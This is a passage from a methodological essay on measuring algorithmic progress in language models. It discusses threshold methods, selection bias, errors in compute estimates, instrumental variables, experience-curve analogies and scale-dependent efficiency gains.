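The critic also thought the method could not be reliable because its results ranged from 1.15 times a year to more than 10^16, depending on the threshold and on which compute estimates were included. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any exact figure, but that most of the results were well above the 3 times a year he had previously believed. The spread undermines the average more than Scher acknowledged. When he dropped one model at a time, the rate for a score of 10 ranged from 1.15 to 10 million times a year. The rate for a score of 20, with eight models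 on the line, stayed between about 8 and 33.

The critic's remaining points were that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks, that contamination grows over time (probably a minor factor), and that newer models often reason at length before answering. Scher accepted the first two as important limitations. He compared reasoning to the transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress, but agreed that reasoning may replace training compute with compute used to answer questions.

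In Scher's own check, Qwen3-30B-A3B beats Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, with about one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year. But the newer model produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that the test cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older. Without their later training, the two models were about equally capable.

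GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker early models lack either a score or a compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with a model that scored far above 5, which exaggerates the fall in compute. Scher gave the three lowest thresholds less weight for this reason.

Choosing the lowest-compute model at each threshold also selects for lucky scores and data errors. An early version of the analysis gave about 200 times a year, partly because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for two small models. Random error has a similar effect. In the invented dataset, an error of 0.2 in a score is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 in compute, so among ten models with identical algorithms and the same score, the best will typically appear to need 4.7 times less compute than average. The lowest compute on record will therefore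 keep falling as more models come out, even if algorithms don't improve.

Scher defends including distilled models when the question is how fast others can catch up. He thinks excluding them is unprincipled because developers will use existing models to train new ones by default. He is right for that question, but he says he did not measure progress at the frontier, so a forecast shouldn't use his result as the efficiency gain exp(b/k).

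In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, while the critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. They therefore disagreed much less about the rate than about the method. Both predictions can now be checked, provided that scores on the index are still comparable with those from 2025.

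Gundlach gives a very different figure in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimating algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. One possible reason for the gap is better training data. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data, but offers this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence.

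### Matched comparisons at fixed capability or fixed compute

Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their 2025 study. They grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide. Within each band, they kept the first model to reach it and each later model that used less compute than all before it. They fitted a line to each band that had at least three models left. Across ten bands, the yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

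The bands overlap, so the ten results are not independent. The falls of 400-fold and 300-fold come from bands that share two thirds of their width. The 0.3-unit width also matters because, with k at 0.168, a model at the bottom of a band needs a sixth of the compute of one at the top, even with identical algorithms. The method selects for low compute, so it favours models near the bottom.

They also held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose. For each of 19 compute levels, they took models within a factor of √2 of that level and fitted a line to the ones that set a new record. The slope, a direct estimate of b, ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

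The two medians are roughly compatible. A 10-fold yearly fall means b/k is 2.30, so a b of 0.4 implies a k of 0.17. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the total trend would be 0.66 units a year. The measured trend is 0.55, with a 95% interval that extends to 0.67. Ho and colleagues nevertheless consider the matched comparisons less reliable than their main estimate because they have so few models for each line.

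A footnote gives an extreme example of what can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that gap as a month of algorithmic progress would mean that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year, which nobody believes. The fivefold gap is a difference between OpenAI and xAI that existed before either model came out, and annualizing it raises it to the twelfth power.

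The same fivefold gap would give a rate of 5 times a year between models a year apart, and 625 times a year between models three months apart. Models have to be at least 2.3 years apart for a fivefold difference between developers to distort the yearly rate by less than a factor of two. The rate of 30,000 times a year in Scher's table has a similar cause. Its line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less compute. Without Grok 3, the rate is still more than 3,000 times a year, because the whole line covers only seven months.

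Estimating k from this pair would not help either. GPT-5 scored 0.14 higher with a fifth of the compute, so the two models alone would give a k of −0.09, which would mean that extra compute makes models worse.

Changing developers can also distort comparisons over longer periods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold. Including small developers makes the fall almost 8,000-fold. The 50-fold comparison starts with Google's Flan-UL2 and ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and the study attributes the fall about equally to progress shared by all developers and to the difference between the two companies. Minitron's low compute figure also leaves out most of the compute used to produce it, because Nvidia cut down a larger model and trained what remained to imitate the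 original.

### Choosing small models and reporting the results

An analyst should write down the rules for including small models before looking at their scores. The best models for estimating k are those trained from scratch, without a teacher model, by a developer that published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. A small model is much more useful if there is also a large model from the same developer and the same months, because the pair is almost a model family. The small models should also come from several developers.

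Counting fine-tuned versions separately makes a dataset look larger than it is. The MMLU-Pro study uses a public leaderboard on which 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models, and versions of one base model share nearly all of their training. One entry per base model is enough, unless the analyst is studying fine-tuning. Small models from the beginning of the period are also worth including, because they let the analyst compare low-compute models over time. Those comparisons may not apply to large models, because Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency gains can depend on compute scale.

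*Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a reasoning model with 370 million parameters in more detail than is available for most small models from that year. Its developers did the pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips within a 30-day allocation. At the chips' peak speed of about 275 trillion operations a second, that is at most 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about one ten-thousandth of what Grok 4 used. They did the reinforcement learning on a single Nvidia desktop machine. They also name four teacher models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Large 3, and describe the few million synthetic documents as critical. The model is therefore unsuitable for estimating k at the frontier, but an analyst studying catch-up could use it.

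For each small model, the record should include:

- parameters, training tokens and repeated passes over the data, with chips and training time as a cross-check
- every teacher, its size, and how many tokens it generated or scored
- the compute used after pre-training, which Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns can now be significant
- the date when the training data end, and any benchmarks that the developers used to guide training
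- how many tokens the model used to answer the test questions, and who ran the test

The analyst should then report k and the efficiency gain with and without the small models, and a third time with the teachers' compute included. In the invented example with distilled models, the three efficiency gains are 2.7, 4.9 and 2.7 times a year. The first two estimates of k differ by 0.038. Because both use the same 100 models, the standard error of that difference is √(0.025² − 0.016²), or 0.019, so the difference is two standard errors. If the example were repeated with new random errors, the difference would be statistically significant only about half the time. A small difference between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that the small models are free of bias. An analyst who can't document how developers trained the small models should use the estimate without them as the main result.

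## Biases that the correlation enlarges, and instruments for compute

In the example with distilled models, the reason the models were small also affected their scores. A similar bias can arise with ordinary models, because developers decide how much compute to use and know more about their own algorithms than the analyst does. Near-collinearity enlarges this bias but doesn't create it.

### Developers choose compute knowing their algorithms

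Whitfill starts from the 2024 language-model regression's assumption that all models released on the same date have equally efficient algorithms. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers had equally good algorithms in 2025. Developers' algorithms surely differ, and the data don't capture all of the difference, because they include each model's size, training data and date but not the quality of its developer's methods. Developers also test their methods in small experiments before committing to a large training run, so they choose their compute with some knowledge of how good their algorithms are. Compute and this unmeasured quality are therefore probably correlated among models released on the same date.

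Let q be a developer's hidden lead or lag, measured in log compute. A developer with q = 0.69 gets as much from each FLOP as others of the same date get from two. The working equation becomes:

performance = a + k × (log(compute) + q) + b × (release date) + error

Any part of algorithmic quality that the date predicts belongs to b, so q is uncorrelated with the date. Let c now stand for the covariance of log compute with q. For each extra unit of off-trend compute, q rises on average by c/var(u), and the regression credits this to compute:

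estimated k = k × (1 + c/var(u))

The estimate of the total trend stays correct, because q has no trend. Since b/k is the total trend divided by k, minus g, an error in k leads to this error in the rate of progress:

bias in b/k = −(b/k + g) × c/(var(u) + c)

Whitfill derives this formula for training data instead of compute and proves that the bias has the opposite sign to c. The proof assumes that datasets have grown, that more data helps, and that algorithms have improved. It also assumes that c is greater than −var(u), because otherwise the estimated k would be zero or negative.

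In the invented dataset, b/k + g is 2.41 and var(u) is 0.645.

| c | Estimated k | Estimated b | Annual efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.156 | 2.0× | 12.3 months |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |
| −0.1 | 0.169 | 0.244 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |

A covariance of 0.1 is not large. It means a model with twice the compute expected for its date tends to have algorithms about 11% more efficient than usual. If all the noise in the invented dataset came from hidden quality, a correlation of only 0.12 between q and off-trend compute would produce this covariance.

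The same covariance does more harm when models stay closer to the compute trend, because var(u) is in the denominator.

| Typical distance from the compute trend | Gain if c = 0.1 | Gain if c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 | 2.5× | 3.0× |
| Factor of 2.2 (invented dataset) | 2.0× | 4.2× |
| Factor of 1.65 | 1.4× | 14× |

Halving sd(u) would double the relative error in k if the correlation between q and off-trend compute stayed the same, even though c would shrink too.

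More data narrow the estimated range for k without removing the bias. With c at 0.1 and 100 models, the 95% range is about 0.18 to 0.28, which includes the true value of 0.20. With 400 models, it is about 0.21 to 0.26, which excludes the true value. The analyst also can't detect the bias by checking whether compute correlates with the regression's residuals, because least squares makes that correlation zero whatever c is.

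### The sign of the bias

Whitfill argues that c could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since good data engineering tends to go with other know-how. In that case c is positive, and the regression underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with much better algorithms may not need as much data. If Anthropic could beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset, and cared only about having the leading model, it would have no reason to use a larger dataset. Then c is negative, and the regression overestimates algorithmic progress.

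The evidence is weak. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares developers' efficiency with the size of their models relative to others from the same period. Developers whose models are ten times larger have an efficiency factor 6.6 points lower, on a scale where small developers score 1 and Microsoft about 60. This points to a negative c, but the estimate is not statistically significant. It also depends on the compute slope in the paper's own regression. If that slope is too high, the regression overpredicts the performance of large models and therefore understates their developers' efficiency.

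Giving each developer its own baseline, as that paper does, removes any advantage that a developer keeps throughout the period. It doesn't remove differences between one developer's models, and a company that has just found a better recipe may well start a large training run then. The paper's sample had too few models to estimate how developers' advantages changed over time. Comparing models of different sizes within a family is safer, because they share a recipe and therefore have the same value of q.

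### How large the bias could be

To see how much selection could matter, Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He assumed that algorithms improved the use of data by 45% a year, about half the rate the study found, and added random differences between developers. He then varied the correlation between those differences and log dataset size, and fitted the regression to 1,000 simulated samples for each correlation.

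| Correlation of hidden quality with log dataset size | Estimated rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| True rate | 45% | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

The percentages are log rates, so 45% means growth by a factor of 1.57 a year. The negative correlation biases the estimate more because c also appears in the denominator of the bias formula. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

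Whitfill also looks for signs of bias in the published estimates. In a controlled experiment, researchers train models with the same algorithms on different amounts of data, so selection can't affect the result. He gives the data exponent from such experiments, equivalent to k₂ in the earlier scaling law, as about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. Since the rate of progress is b₂/k₂, he calculates as a first pass that the regression overstates progress by a factor of around nine. He adds that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

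The factor depends on which exponents one compares. Whitfill attributes the 0.37 both to Hoffmann and colleagues, who ran the original Chinchilla experiments, and to a later re-analysis by Besiroglu and others. That re-analysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reports 0.366, while Hoffmann and colleagues had reported 0.285. Using 0.285 would make the factor about seven. The published version of the regression has an exponent of 0.030 instead of 0.040, which would raise the factor to about twelve with the re-analysed exponent.

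A more serious problem with the factor of nine is that it raises k₂ to 0.37 without changing b₂. Selection bias doesn't change the total trend, so if it made k₂ too low, it also made b₂ too high, and the analyst has to correct both. By the bias formula, the two simulation results in the table imply that the study's training sets grew about 2.6-fold a year. With that growth and a k₂ of 0.37, larger datasets alone would have reduced the data part of the loss several times faster than the regression's total trend, so b₂ would have to be negative, meaning that algorithms were getting worse. Selection therefore can't explain most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04, at least in Whitfill's simplified equation.

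Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over much of that range, scaling laws with small and large exponents predict similar slopes. The predictions clearly diverge only below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP or above 10^22 FLOP, so the data do little to distinguish between the exponents.

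Another possible reason is that the experimental scaling law has a floor of about 1.7 for the loss, while the regression's preferred equation has none. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.28 when a very large model's data increases from 10 to 100 billion tokens, but the whole loss falls with an exponent of only about 0.06, close to the regression's 0.04. Ho and colleagues considered this explanation but gave it little weight, because adding a floor barely changed their exponents. However, they could not estimate the floor well from their data, so this check is inconclusive.

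### Errors in compute estimates

Selection can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction, but random errors in recorded compute make progress look too fast. If a database lists twice the compute a model used, the model seems to perform badly for its compute, and if it lists half, the model seems unusually good. These errors therefore act like a negative c, even when developers' choices cause no bias.

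Suppose the recorded compute in the invented dataset is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, so the errors in log compute have a standard deviation of 0.69 and a variance of 0.48. The regression multiplies the true k by the share of off-trend variation that is real:

0.645/(0.645 + 0.48) = 0.57

The estimate of k falls by 43%, from 0.200 to 0.115. The total trend is still 0.482, so the apparent efficiency gain is 16-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, and efficiency appears to double every 3 months instead of every 8.3.

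Standard checks would make these data look better than the accurate data. The typical distance from the compute trend rises from a factor of 2.2 to 2.9, so the data seem to contain more information about k. The standard error also falls, from 0.025 to 0.021, but the 95% range of 0.073 to 0.156 excludes the true value.

A compute estimate could realistically be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives a 90% interval for each of three levels of confidence. The table converts these intervals to standard deviations, assuming that errors in log compute are normally distributed. It also shows what would happen if every model in the invented dataset had errors of that size.

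| Confidence level | 90% interval | Standard deviation, as a factor | Estimated k | Apparent annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 1.9 | 0.118 | 14× |
| Likely | within 10× | 4.1 | 0.050 | about 4,000× |
| Speculative | within 31× | 8 | 0.026 | over 10 million× |

The last two results are implausible. Real datasets mix the three confidence levels, and the intervals overstate some of the errors in compute, because the "confident" level includes models whose developers published all the details, and because each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. But Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, so the errors are large for some of the models that matter most to the frontier trend.

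The MMLU-Pro study has this problem too. It takes the compute of many large proprietary models from estimates on a single website. Its figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The study finds that GPT-4.5 is unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, but that finding would also result from overestimating its compute. The results are similar without the website's estimates, which is reassuring about the study's main conclusions but not about its finding on GPT-4.5.

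Using a separate baseline for each developer reduces selection bias but makes this problem worse, because it removes real differences in compute between developers and leaves the errors in each model's figure. If the baselines removed half of the real off-trend variation in the invented dataset and none of the errors, k would shrink by 60% instead of 43%.

Some errors do not shrink the estimate of k. When a detail is missing, someone estimating compute may fill in a typical value, such as the 30 to 50% of peak speed that chips usually reach in large training runs. The recorded figures then vary less than the true ones. If the true values scatter randomly around the recorded figures, the estimate of k is less precise but unbiased.

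Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are biased as well as noisy. When other information is scarce, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. A model with good algorithms then appears in the database as a high-compute model with ordinary algorithms. Using that estimate to explain the model's performance would be circular, so Epoch AI marks such estimates in the database and says analysts should exclude them.

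An analyst who knows the variance of the errors can correct k by dividing it by the share of variation that is real. But the result is sensitive to the assumed size of the errors. If the analyst in the example assumed a typical error of a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the corrected gain would still be about 9 times a year. A better method is to estimate compute in two ways, from the number of operations and from the chips and training time. If the two estimates' errors are unrelated, only true compute makes the estimates vary together, so the analyst can use one as an instrument for the other. This removes the effect of random errors but not selection bias, because both estimates measure the compute that the developer chose.

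### What a valid instrument needs

To remove selection bias, the analyst needs an instrument that changes compute for reasons unrelated to the developer's algorithms. It has to meet three conditions:

- It must move compute away from the trend. Cheaper chips that raise everyone's compute at a steady pace do not help, because that growth is already part of g.
- It must be unrelated to hidden quality, so it cannot favour developers with better or worse algorithms.
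- It must affect performance only through training compute. This is the exclusion condition, and for AI it is usually the hardest to satisfy.

Suppose late chip deliveries halve the compute of a randomly chosen half of the invented models. On average, the affected models have log compute 0.693 lower and scores 0.139 lower than other models of the same date. Dividing the difference in score by the difference in log compute gives k = 0.200. Hidden quality doesn't affect this estimate, because it is the same on average in both groups.

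The estimate is less precise than the ordinary regression's because it uses only the variation in compute that the delays caused. Its standard error is 0.058, more than twice the ordinary regression's 0.025. The 95% range for k corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.1 to about 60 times a year. The analyst would need over 500 models to match the ordinary regression's precision.

A small violation of the exclusion condition can also make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the delayed engineers use the wait to improve their recipe by three months' worth of normal algorithmic progress, beyond what the release date accounts for. This adds 0.05 to their scores, so the difference between the groups falls to 0.089. The estimate of k then falls to 0.128, and the apparent efficiency gain rises to a factor of 11 per year.

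### Possible instruments for compute

Chip delivery delays would work best as an instrument for compute if they came after a developer had settled on its training recipe and shortly before training began. The analyst would need to know how much compute the developer had planned to use. Even then, a chip maker short of chips might supply its most promising customers first, and those may have the best algorithms.

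Export controls can cause large changes in compute, and governments don't base them on small differences between companies' recipes. But a developer that can't buy the best chips has a strong reason to find methods that need less compute. If it succeeds, its models lose less performance than they would from the fall in compute alone, and the estimate of k is too low. The controls also affect every developer in a country at once, so a hundred affected models may provide little more evidence than one comparison between two countries.

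Sudden funding has the opposite problem. Investors prefer companies with promising algorithms, and the companies spend some of the money on researchers and data. Both make the estimate of k too high and make algorithmic progress look too slow. A grant that pays only for compute would be better, if the sponsor doesn't choose recipients for the quality of their methods.

Random assignment is the most convincing option, and Whitfill recommends it too. A program that gives developers free time on its chips could set the size of each allocation by lottery. If developers submitted their recipes before the draw, the larger allocations could affect performance only through compute. If they could change their recipes afterwards, the result would combine the effect of compute with that of developers' adjustments to it. That may be closer to what a forecaster wants, but it isn't k with algorithms held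 fixed. Such allocations would also be far smaller than frontier training runs.

Whitfill suggests looking for a natural instrument but doesn't name one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an instrument to study a related question, how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. The study compares companies' ratio of research compute to staff with the cost of researchers relative to compute. Rising productivity could affect both, so it uses local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for relative cost. The same instrument would be less convincing for the compute slope, because high wages might lead a company to buy more compute but also to hire fewer researchers, which would affect its algorithms.

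### The same problem in production costs

Economists have long faced this problem with manufactured goods. The cost of many products falls as companies gain experience, usually measured by cumulative production (Wright's law). It also falls with time (Moore's law in its general form). Production usually grows exponentially, so experience and time rise together, much as compute and release date do.

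Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, using 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, predicted the costs in later years, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good.

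The near-tie follows from a relationship that Sahal pointed out in 1979. If costs fall at a steady rate m and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, then cost also falls as a power of cumulative production, with an exponent of m/g. For the same reason, the invented dataset gave a k of 0.342 when every model was on the compute trend and the regression left out the date. Nagy and colleagues found that the exponents in their data were close to those Sahal's formula predicts.

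One of the six laws combined experience and time, like the working equation for AI. It fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were large and inconsistent, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They concluded that only technologies whose production had not grown exponentially could show which law was right, and their database had too few. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate.

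*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production during the Second World War. Production grew enormously and then fell, so experience was much less closely tied to time than usual. For example, Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was producing 400 a month by September. Production had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car continued to fall.

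The war also helped separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of cost on production. In peacetime, lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales, so the relationship between experience and cost partly reflects the second effect. A similar problem arises when developers choose compute based on their algorithms. During the war, the armed forces ordered according to battlefield needs, and an official procurement review in 1943 stated that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

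Lafond and colleagues regressed the change in log cost on the change in log experience in three datasets, with a constant for the part of the cost decline that happened regardless of experience.

| Measure of cost | Series used | Correlation of log experience with time | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.81 | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 523 products | 0.59 | 60% |
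| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 0.86 | 54% |

These correlations multiply the variance of the estimates by about 1.5 to 4, compared with 10 in the invented dataset. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) also conclude, in the version published in an economic history journal, that experience and time contributed in roughly similar proportions.

The results are less certain for contract prices. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was too large to rule out the original estimate. The result for labour held up in the same test.

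Wartime demand isn't a perfect instrument either. Efficient suppliers could expect more orders, and the government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aircraft. Federal research spending also grew rapidly during the war, which could inflate the estimated effects of both experience and time. Lafond and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because much of the research went into better weapons rather than cheaper production. Using a sudden change in AI training compute as an instrument would raise the same concern if spending on algorithms changed with it.

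## When the gain from better algorithms depends on compute

The calculations so far have used the same efficiency gain per year, exp(b/k), for models of every size. On a plot of performance against log compute, better algorithms then move the line to the left without tilting it, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for one a million times larger. Some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, make the line steeper instead, as a new architecture might. They raise the compute slope k, so the saving grows with the amount of compute.

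### Adding an interaction term

To allow for scale dependence, an analyst can add the product of log compute and release date, called an interaction term, to the working equation:

performance = a + kx + bt + dxt + error

Here x is log compute and t is the release date in years, both measured from the middle of the trend. The compute slope is now k + dt, so it changes over the years. The time slope is b + dx, so if d is positive, better algorithms help large models more than small ones.

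Suppose d is 0.02 in the invented dataset, and k and b are both still 0.2 at the middle of the trend. In the middle year, required compute falls at a rate of 4.3-fold a year for models with 100 times the typical compute, but only 1.7-fold a year for models with a hundredth of the typical compute.

If every model is on the compute trend, x equals gt and the new term becomes dgt². The slope of the total trend then rises from 0.31 a year at the start of the period to 0.65 at the end. Two other explanations would account for exactly the same increase.

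| Explanation | Compute slope, start to end | Time slope, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms help more at larger scale | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Algorithmic progress speeds up equally at every scale | 0.20 throughout | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Extra compute helps more at larger scale, whatever the algorithm | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.20 throughout |

Off-trend models help only a little. With the 100 invented models, the standard error of d is 0.005 if the analyst rules out the other two explanations in advance, so a d of 0.02 is four standard errors from zero. The standard error rises to 0.014 if the analyst allows for algorithmic progress speeding up, and to 0.064 if the analyst also allows the effect of compute to bend. In that last case, the analyst would need about 4,000 models for a d of 0.02 to be two standard errors from zero.

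Two model families would distinguish these explanations better. Suppose one developer trains four sizes with the algorithms from the start of the period, and another trains the same four sizes with the algorithms from the end. The slopes should differ by 0.12 if d is 0.02, and be equal under the other two explanations. Each slope has a standard error of 0.016, as calculated earlier, so a difference of 0.12 would be more than five times its standard error.

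Ho and colleagues had no such pair. In their benchmark study, they note that required compute might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but say they lack the data to test this and assume the two rates are equal. Their three LLaMA slopes don't rise with time (the newest family has the lowest), but each family has only four models and training may have differed, so this is very weak evidence against scale dependence.

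### One new architecture, adopted once

A single algorithmic change can look like steady progress for years. Suppose all developers in the invented dataset switch to a new architecture on the same day and never improve their algorithms again. The old architecture has a k of 0.20 and the new one has a k of 0.342. The two perform equally well at the amount of compute developers use on the day of the switch. Compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, so performance rises by 1.41 × 0.342 = 0.482 a year, the same total trend as before.

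| Years since the switch | Compute used | Extra compute the old architecture would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 4.1× | 2.7× |
| 2 | 17× | 7.4× |
| 4 | 280× | 55× |
| 6 | 4,750× | 400× |

Efficiency measured against the old architecture improves 2.7-fold every year, the same rate as in the original dataset. But a developer who kept training models of the same size would see no improvement.

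*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example with real architectures, and concludes that the 8-month doubling time from the 2024 language-model regression is mostly an artifact of this kind. A reader objected that the regression includes models of many sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should show no progress, although the correlation between compute and date makes the results very noisy.

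The reader is right about data from after the switch. With 100 models scattered around the compute trend as before, the regression would give a k near 0.342 and a b near zero, with a standard error of 0.037, small enough to rule out a b of 0.2. The false progress appears only if the analyst takes k from a family that used the old architecture.

Data from both sides of the switch are more misleading. Suppose the switch comes halfway through the six years, and on that day the new architecture already performs as well as the old one would with 50 times the compute. The regression has to fit one straight line in time, so it spreads the jump over the whole period and estimates that efficiency roughly doubles every year. The 2024 study covers 2012 to 2023, which includes a real switch from earlier architectures to the transformer. The study's equations with separate scaling slopes for each architecture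 predicted about as well as its preferred equation, so the fit could not settle whether the slopes differ.

### Testing old and new algorithms at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of model themselves rather than use the historical data. They first ran ablations, which undo one improvement at a time. They replaced individual components of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss.

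Most of the gains were small. Changing where the network normalizes its internal signals cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44. Schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, differed by less than 5%.

The gains also didn't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components at once. The separate results implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it.

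They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Adding rough estimates from other studies for better data, better division of text into tokens, and mixture of experts (an architecture that uses only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the 2024 regression.

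The ablations were run at a single small scale, so Gundlach and colleagues next trained each kind of model at many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law in compute to the remainder. If performance is defined as minus the logarithm of that remainder, the fitted exponents are values of k.

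| Model | Exponent (k) | Fall in the remaining loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes between them save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The optimizer didn't affect the exponent much either. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so its disadvantage grows with scale. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the lines to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

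The exponents also determine how quickly the advantage grows. To match a transformer, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows about 1.7-fold a year without any new ideas.

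### Rebuilding the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent change, this one in how developers divide compute between model size and training data rather than in architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws and recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and training data in roughly equal proportion. The Kaplan rule works well for small models but leaves large ones with too little data.

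Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the loss under each rule and work out how much extra compute the wrong one requires. They estimate that switching rules reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. They assume that developers followed one rule and then the other, but acknowledge that for many models they don't know which recipe the developers used.

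At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level of notable models in 2023 on their trend line, the reconstruction has three parts:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to a transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule | 352× |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total in log terms, but the total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small untested innovations, or an error in their exponents could explain the difference. The 22,000-fold figure is so uncertain that coming within a factor of 6.5 of it doesn't confirm much.

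If the reconstruction is roughly right, developers with little compute have gained far less from algorithms than the headline rates imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold hardware gain they attribute to Moore's law over the same period.

### How far the experiments reach

The largest transformer in the experiments has 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the transformer's line by a factor of about 65,000 in compute, and the LSTM's by about twice that. Epoch AI described an earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating" by five orders of magnitude, and pointed out that the strength of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

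Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger. If they keep the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they instead keep the fitted coefficient, which also changes the predictions within the experiments, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is more sensible because it is consistent with the measurements, but it still spans a factor of 74. In their earlier abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, they gave the total as 6,930. Their revision halved that total but barely changed the share due to scale-dependent changes.

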